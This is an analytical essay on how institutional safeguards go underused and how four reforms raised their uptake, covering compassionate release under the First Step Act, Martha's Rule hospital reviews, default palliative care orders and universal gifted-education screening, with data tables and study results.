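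In 2013 the Justice Department's inspector general criticised the Bureau of Prisons for running its compassionate release programme poorly and inconsistently, and thought it had probably failed to consider some prisoners who might have qualified (Doyle, *Federal Compassionate Release After the First Step Act*, 2022). At that time, a prisoner's request went no further if the Bureau did not respond. The First Step Act, in force since 21 December 2018, lets prisoners file their own motions. They must still ask the warden first, but they can generally go to court 30 days after the warden receives the request, even if the Bureau has not responded.

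The figures up to 2020 come from *Compassionate Release* (Zibulsky, Kitchens and colleagues, 2022), and the later ones come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compassionate Release Data Report* (2026). Federal fiscal years begin in October.

| Period | Granted | Share denied | Who filed the successful motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2018, old rule | 24 | not collected | The Bureau |
| First year of the new rule | 145 | not collected | Prisoners 96, the Bureau 47, unknown 2 |
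| October 2019 to March 2020 | 91 | 47% | – |
| Fiscal 2020, including those six months | 1,805 | 74% | Prisoners 96%, the Bureau 1%, mostly joint motions for the rest |
| Fiscal 2022 | 642 | 88% | – |
| Fiscal 2023 | 442 | 86% | – |
| Fiscal 2024 | 485 | 84% | – |
| Fiscal 2025 | 394 | 86% | Prisoners 369, the Bureau 16, joint motions 9 |

Grants rose sixfold in the first year of the new rule, before the pandemic. Prisoners' own motions account for about four-fifths of the increase, but the Bureau's successful motions also nearly doubled, from 24 to 47. The Bureau may have become more willing to file once prisoners could go to court without it, or it may have been responding to political pressure, since Congress had titled the change "Increasing the Use and Transparency of Compassionate Release".

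Most of the later surge was due to COVID-19. Courts granted 91 motions in the six months to March 2020, a pace of about 180 a year, and 1,714 in the next six months. They cited the risk from the virus in 71.5 per cent of the year's grants. Comparing 24 grants with 1,805 would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of the new rule alone.

Under the old rule, which required the Bureau to file the motion, few of the prisoners whose sentences courts shortened during the pandemic would probably have reached a judge. About 20,000 prisoners asked the Bureau for compassionate release between October 2019 and December 2020. In fiscal 2020, which covers most of that period, courts granted only about 22 motions that the Bureau had filed. The Bureau might have filed more if prisoners had been unable to file their own, and it used a separate emergency power to move thousands of people to home confinement.

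### What a denied motion means

Courts now deny about six in seven motions. The Bureau's motions seem to have failed much less often, since every prisoner denied release in fiscal 2020 had filed his own. This suggests that the Bureau filed very few unwarranted motions, but it may have done so by filing only in the clearest cases and missing many other deserving ones.

The first prisoners to file may also have had unusually strong cases. In October 2019 courts granted 22 of the 28 motions they decided. By March 2020, before the surge, they were granting 18 of 44, and by September the share granted had fallen to a fifth.

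A denial does not always mean that the prisoner failed to qualify. In about a third of the denials in fiscal 2020, courts cited the prisoner's failure to complete the required steps with the Bureau first, according to Reason's *Compassionate Releases of Federal Prisoners Surged During the Pandemic*. They cited danger to the public in less than a quarter. Outcomes also vary widely between courts. In fiscal 2025, federal courts in southern Iowa denied all 81 of the motions they decided, while those in Montana granted 14 of 25. Differences in the prisoners' circumstances probably do not fully explain a gap that large.

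The government's opposition to successful motions is more direct evidence that officials would not have filed them. In fiscal 2020 government lawyers opposed 56 per cent of the motions that prisoners filed and won. One prisoner who won, Atilano Dominguez, was 80, mostly used a wheelchair and had served 27 years of a life sentence for marijuana offences. Prosecutors opposed his motion, arguing that he might reoffend and that the court had sentenced him knowing he could die in prison. A judge ordered his release in September 2020.

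The figures for fiscal 2025 do not show how many more dying prisoners the new rule helps. In November 2023 the Sentencing Commission expanded the list of acceptable reasons for release. Courts cited an unusually long sentence combined with a change in the law in 80 of the 394 grants in fiscal 2025, a serious medical condition in 71 and a terminal illness in 28. The data lack the courts' reasons for another 53. Nobody has counted the prisoners who meet the criteria, so the use rate is unknown under both rules.

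The Bureau filed only 16 of the successful motions in fiscal 2025, fewer than in the last year when only the Bureau could file. If its staff now assume that prisoners will file for themselves, those too ill or confused to do so may be worse off than before. Courts cited serious functional or cognitive impairment in only four grants. This may be because few prisoners had such an impairment, or because few of those who did were able to file.

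### Adding patients and families

Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in an English hospital. Her parents had repeatedly warned that she was getting worse, but they could not make anyone outside the team treating her come and see her. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier.

Martha's Rule gives patients and their relatives a number to call for an urgent review by a different team. Staff can use it too, if they think colleagues are not responding to their concerns. Hospitals must also ask inpatients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse, and act on the answers. The first 143 sites began introducing the scheme in May 2024. According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule*, every NHS hospital trust must have all three parts in place by 31 March 2027.

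NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) gives the latest total, and *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, gives the breakdown to July.

| Calls from September 2024 to | Total | About a patient who was deteriorating | Led to a change in treatment, including transfers | Led to a transfer |
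|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 13,481 | 4,336 | 2,504 | 574 |
| May 2026 | 16,160 | 4,986 | 2,965 | 664 |
| July 2026 | 19,177 | 5,660 | – | 749 |

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the destinations of the 574 transfers up to March. Only 200 were to intensive care or a high-dependency unit, which provides a level of care between an ordinary ward and intensive care. The others included 203 referrals to a specialist or a specialist ward and 55 transfers to a specialist hospital or unit. If the proportions stayed the same to July, about 260 of the 749 transfers were to intensive or high-dependency care.

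Families and carers made 72 per cent of the calls up to March, and patients and staff made 14 per cent each. Staff were more often right about deterioration.

| Caller | Calls to March 2026 | Patient was deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Reviewers could often do something useful when relatives called about a patient who was not deteriorating. Of these calls, 37 per cent revealed another clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication, and another 37 per cent were about poor communication or planning for discharge. However, sending an intensive care nurse may be an expensive way to help a family who only need to know when the patient is going home.

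In the threshold model of hospital calls, letting relatives call helps because they weigh different consequences from staff. A daughter may fear annoying the ward staff, as a nurse fears criticism, but she has far more to lose if nobody comes. About 19 per cent of all calls up to March led to a transfer or another change in treatment. That is close to the nurse's 20 per cent threshold in the earlier example and far above the patient's 1 per cent, so on those figures even more calls would be worthwhile.

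The number of calls is also still small. NHS England counted 1,180 in March 2026, fewer than one for every 1,000 of the roughly 1.5 million hospital admissions in a typical month, though many of those admissions were to wards that had not introduced the scheme. Part of the growth in calls comes from new sites joining, but the average per reporting site also rose, from 1.7 calls in September 2024 to 5.5 in March 2026.

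### Patients the early warning score did not pick out

Hospitals in England use an early warning score, which combines measurements such as pulse and temperature, to decide when staff should escalate a patient's care. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the Martha's Rule calls about deterioration made from June 2025 to March 2026. In 81 per cent of those cases, the score was too low to require escalation. Most of these patients were still transferred or had their treatment changed.

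| Score before the call | Calls | Transfer | Other change in treatment | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low to require escalation | 1,816 | 14% | 55% | 31% |
| High enough to require escalation | 439 | 21% | 62% | 18% |

Relatives of the patients with low scores had noticed something that the measurements did not yet show. Staff had not missed these patients, at least under the score's criteria, so Martha's Rule in effect added worry as another criterion. Nurses in many hospitals can already call an emergency team because they are worried, but a relative knows better than a nurse how the patient normally talks or behaves.

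The cases of the 439 patients with high scores are more like the missed and late calls that researchers find in charts. Some of these patients may have been waiting for a review that staff had already requested. For others, the score should have led staff to act, but the patient was seen because of the call.

However, NHS England warns against using these figures to compare ways of detecting deterioration. The table covers only patients about whom someone made a Martha's Rule call and leaves out patients whom staff escalated because of a high score without such a call. It therefore does not show that relatives detect more deterioration than the score does.

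### What a comparison group would add

NHS England says early evidence "suggests Martha's Rule is saving lives". That is plausible, since some of these patients needed intensive care urgently, but the counts record only what happened after each call, not what would have happened without it.

A patient who received antibiotics an hour after her husband called might have received them anyway two hours later, on the next ward round. Nurses might also have used the new number when they would otherwise have called the emergency team. But the scheme may have benefits that the counts don't include. A doctor who knows that a family can call another team may listen to them sooner, so nobody needs to call.

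To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare deaths, cardiac arrests and emergency admissions to intensive care in hospitals with and without the scheme. The staged introduction allowed such a comparison, because the 143 pilot sites started about a year before the rest. But those hospitals had chosen to join early, and they may already have been better at responding to deterioration. The comparison would have been much stronger if NHS England had chosen at random which hospitals started first.

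The National Institute for Health and Care Research will fund a national evaluation of outcomes. An interim study of three hospitals, described in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), found that patients, families and staff felt Martha's Rule gave them more of a voice. It also found barriers for people who are isolated, have a cognitive impairment or do not speak English well. In a survey of 2,047 people, 32 per cent had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know about it.

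These barriers weaken the safeguard for the patients who depend on it most. Someone with dementia and no visitors cannot easily notice her own decline, ask for a review, or rely on a relative to do these things for her. She still needs staff to act, as does a federal prisoner who is too confused to file a motion.

### Changing what happens if nobody acts

People tend to keep the option that applies if they do nothing, which psychologists call the default effect. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online to imagine they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When they had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82 per cent remained donors. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79 per cent agreed.

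The answers from the third group suggest that having to opt in had deterred many people who were willing to donate. Changing a default takes effort, and people may also read the default as a recommendation. In a hospital, a default can also make a referral less awkward. A doctor who asks for a specialist may seem to admit that her own care is inadequate, but she won't if the computer requests one for every similar patient.

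Palliative care is a good test of this idea. Its specialists treat pain and other symptoms in seriously ill people, and help patients and their families decide what treatment they want. They can work alongside doctors who are still trying to prolong the patient's life, but they normally see a hospital patient only if the doctor in charge requests a consultation.

In *Default Palliative Care Consultation for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients*, Courtright and colleagues (2024) tested automatic requests for palliative care consultation in a stepped-wedge trial at 11 US hospitals. In this design, all the hospitals began with their usual practice and switched to the default at different times, in a random order, so the researchers could compare hospitals that had switched with those that had not.

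The patients were at least 65 and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Under the default, the electronic record ordered a consultation for each of them, and the doctor could cancel it. The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours.

| Result | Usual practice | Default order |
|---|---|---|
| Had a palliative care consultation | 16.6% | 43.9% |
| Average time from admission to consultation | 4.6 days | 3.4 days |

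The default more than doubled the consultation rate, but more than half of the patients in the default group still did not have a consultation. After an order is placed, the doctor may cancel it, the patient may decline or go home, or the palliative care team may be too busy. Councils in England had a similar problem when care home applications increased faster than they could assess them.

The default did not shorten hospital stays, the trial's main outcome. The median stay was 0.5 per cent shorter after adjustment, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.5 per cent shorter to 2.5 per cent longer. Deaths in hospital were also similar.

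This null result is more informative than the one in the MERIT trial of emergency teams, because the default clearly changed what staff did and the estimate is precise. Some patients may still have benefited. Only about 27 in every 100 had a consultation because of the default, and the trial cannot rule out an average reduction of 3.5 per cent in length of stay. If those 27 accounted for all of a reduction that size, their stays would have been roughly 13 per cent shorter (3.5 ÷ 0.27).

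Length of stay also measures the benefits of palliative care only indirectly. A patient may spend just as long in hospital but have less pain, or avoid a treatment she did not want. Under the default, the odds of leaving hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order were 40 per cent higher, and the odds of discharge to hospice care 30 per cent higher. These changes suggest that the consultations affected decisions. They were improvements if they reflected what patients wanted, but the researchers used hospital records and did not ask patients.

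### Opt-out advocacy for detained patients

The Mental Health Act 2025 applies the same idea to people detained in hospitals in England for psychiatric treatment. These patients already have a right to an Independent Mental Health Advocate, who can explain their rights, help them take part in decisions and support them if they challenge their detention. Hospital staff must tell patients about the service, but usually a patient has to ask for an advocate or a staff member has to refer them.

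In *The Right to Be Heard* (2012), Newbigging and colleagues found that uptake of advocacy was uneven and that the people who most needed an advocate were often the least likely to have one. These included people with learning disabilities, older people with dementia and people from minority ethnic groups. A patient who arrives during a psychotic episode may not take in what a nurse tells her about advocacy that day. Staff may also think she does not need an advocate because they already have her interests at heart.

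Under the new system, the hospital must tell the advocacy service about every detained patient who qualifies. An advocate then visits and asks whether the patient wants help. The patient can refuse, but no longer has to know about the service and ask for it. Voluntary patients also gain a right to an advocate, but they will still have to ask for one.

The Act became law on 30 October 2025, but the opt-out system takes effect only when ministers bring it into force through separate regulations. They expected the whole Act to take up to ten years to implement. One reason for a slow start is that advocacy services need enough advocates to visit everyone. With too few, patients who would never have asked for an advocate would be left waiting for one.

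The effect on patients will also be hard to predict from the number of visits. Some patients will accept an advocate mainly because one has turned up, and may have little for the advocate to do, while others will learn for the first time that they can appeal against their detention.

### Screening everyone

Changing a default works only if the institution can identify the eligible cases. The electronic record could pick out patients with advanced lung disease because doctors had already diagnosed them. If nobody has recognised who qualifies, the institution has to examine everyone.

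The clearest measure of what this change can reveal comes from schools, where the issue is opportunity rather than protection. *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students in gifted education* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) studied a large school district in Florida. Children there needed an IQ of at least 130 to join the gifted programme, or 116 if their family had a low income or they were still learning English. But a psychologist usually tested a child only after a parent or teacher suggested it.

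In 2005 the district began giving a short non-verbal test to all children in second grade, aged about seven or eight. Those who scored high enough went on to the full IQ test. The criteria for the programme did not change, so parents and teachers would have missed most of the additional children who qualified.

| Group | Increase in the share placed in gifted programmes | Share that referral had been finding, if screening found everyone |
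|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged children | 180% | 36% |
| Hispanic children | 130% | 43% |
| Black children | 80% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the increases. If the number of disadvantaged children in the programme became 2.8 times as large, referral alone had been finding 1 ÷ 2.8, or 36 per cent, of the larger number. The true share was probably lower, because a short test misses some children who would have passed the full one. However, IQ scores vary a little from day to day, so when a district tests more children, the larger number includes a few who would have failed on another day. Leaving them out would raise the share.

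This figure is much closer to a use rate than most figures for police custody or hospitals, because eligibility depended on a test score rather than on what teachers had noticed or written down. Teachers also had no obvious reason to hold back a bright child from a poor family. The gap therefore suggests that well-meaning staff can miss more than half of eligible cases in some groups simply because they do not recognise them.

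The percentages do not apply to other safeguards. A bright child shows a teacher different signs than a frightened suspect shows a custody officer, and the teacher has months to notice them. The effects of missing the signs also differ, since a child who is left out of a gifted class is not usually in danger.

Placement in the district's separate classes did not necessarily help the children learn more. An earlier study, *Does Gifted Education Work? For Which Students?* (Card and Giuliano, 2014), compared children who scored just above the IQ cut-offs with those just below and found no difference in reading or mathematics at the end of fourth grade. Children who got into the same classes because of high marks in the previous year's state tests did gain, especially if they were Black, Hispanic or from low-income families. So even if the district had measured IQ perfectly, IQ could still have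 been the wrong criterion for deciding who would benefit.

An example shows the drawback of screening everyone. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people qualify for a safeguard. Staff refer 300 people for a full assessment, and 200 of them qualify. If everyone instead takes a short test, it detects 80 per cent of those who qualify and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Staff referral | Short test for everyone |
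|---|---|---|
| Short tests | 0 | 10,000 |
| Full assessments | 300 | 1,350 |
| Eligible people found | 200 | 400 |
| Eligible people missed | 300 | 100 |
| Full assessments that were unnecessary | 100 | 950 |

Screening finds twice as many eligible people, but finding each additional person takes about five full assessments and 50 short tests. This may be worthwhile when a missed case can lead to a wrongful conviction, but not when the safeguard does little for the people it reaches. The Florida district later suspended universal screening because of budget cuts, and the gaps between groups returned.

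### Comparing the four changes

| Change | Gain in use | False alarms | Main cost | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners can file their own motions | Grants rose from 24 to 145 a year before the pandemic | Courts denied 86% of motions in fiscal 2025, some on procedural grounds | About seven court decisions for each grant | Shorter sentences, by an average of 59 months in fiscal 2020 |
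| Patients and families can call a review team | 19,177 calls in 23 months, with no figure for how many reviews would have happened anyway | About 70% of calls were not about deterioration, though many found another problem | The review team's time | Not yet compared with hospitals that lacked the scheme |
| The record orders a palliative care consultation | From 16.6% to 43.9% of patients | Not measured | Specialists' time | No change in length of stay, more discharges to hospice |
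| The school district tests every child | Placement rose by 180% among disadvantaged children | Some children passed the short test and failed the full one | Testing everyone, then more full tests | No gain in test scores near the IQ cut-offs |

The evidence that these changes increased use varies in strength. The palliative care trial provides the strongest evidence because the researchers randomised when each hospital switched. The evidence for compassionate release and the Florida schools comes mainly from comparisons over time, although the increases were large and followed directly from the new rules. Martha's Rule has the most detailed counts of what happened after each call, but the weakest evidence for the effect of the rule change.

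Compassionate release has the most obvious effect on outcomes because when a court shortens a sentence, the prisoner spends less time in prison. By contrast, a palliative care consultation or a place in a gifted class helps only if the care or teaching that follows is useful.

The four changes also address different reasons for low use. Allowing prisoners to file their own motions bypasses officials who have reasons not to ask. A default order would help less if those officials could cancel it without explanation. Universal screening finds people nobody has noticed, but it doesn't stop a custody officer who sees the result from deciding that the offence is too minor to justify using the safeguard. Full automation, such as a camera that starts when an officer draws a weapon or a classifier that checks an AI agent's commands, removes the decision to activate but still needs criteria that pick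 out the right cases.

Some of these changes can be combined. A prison could let prisoners file for themselves and also require its doctors to notify a lawyer whenever they diagnose a terminal illness. A hospital could keep its telephone number for families and have a nurse from another ward visit patients who have no visitors. The extra step takes little work when it covers only people who cannot act for themselves, but someone then has to identify them.
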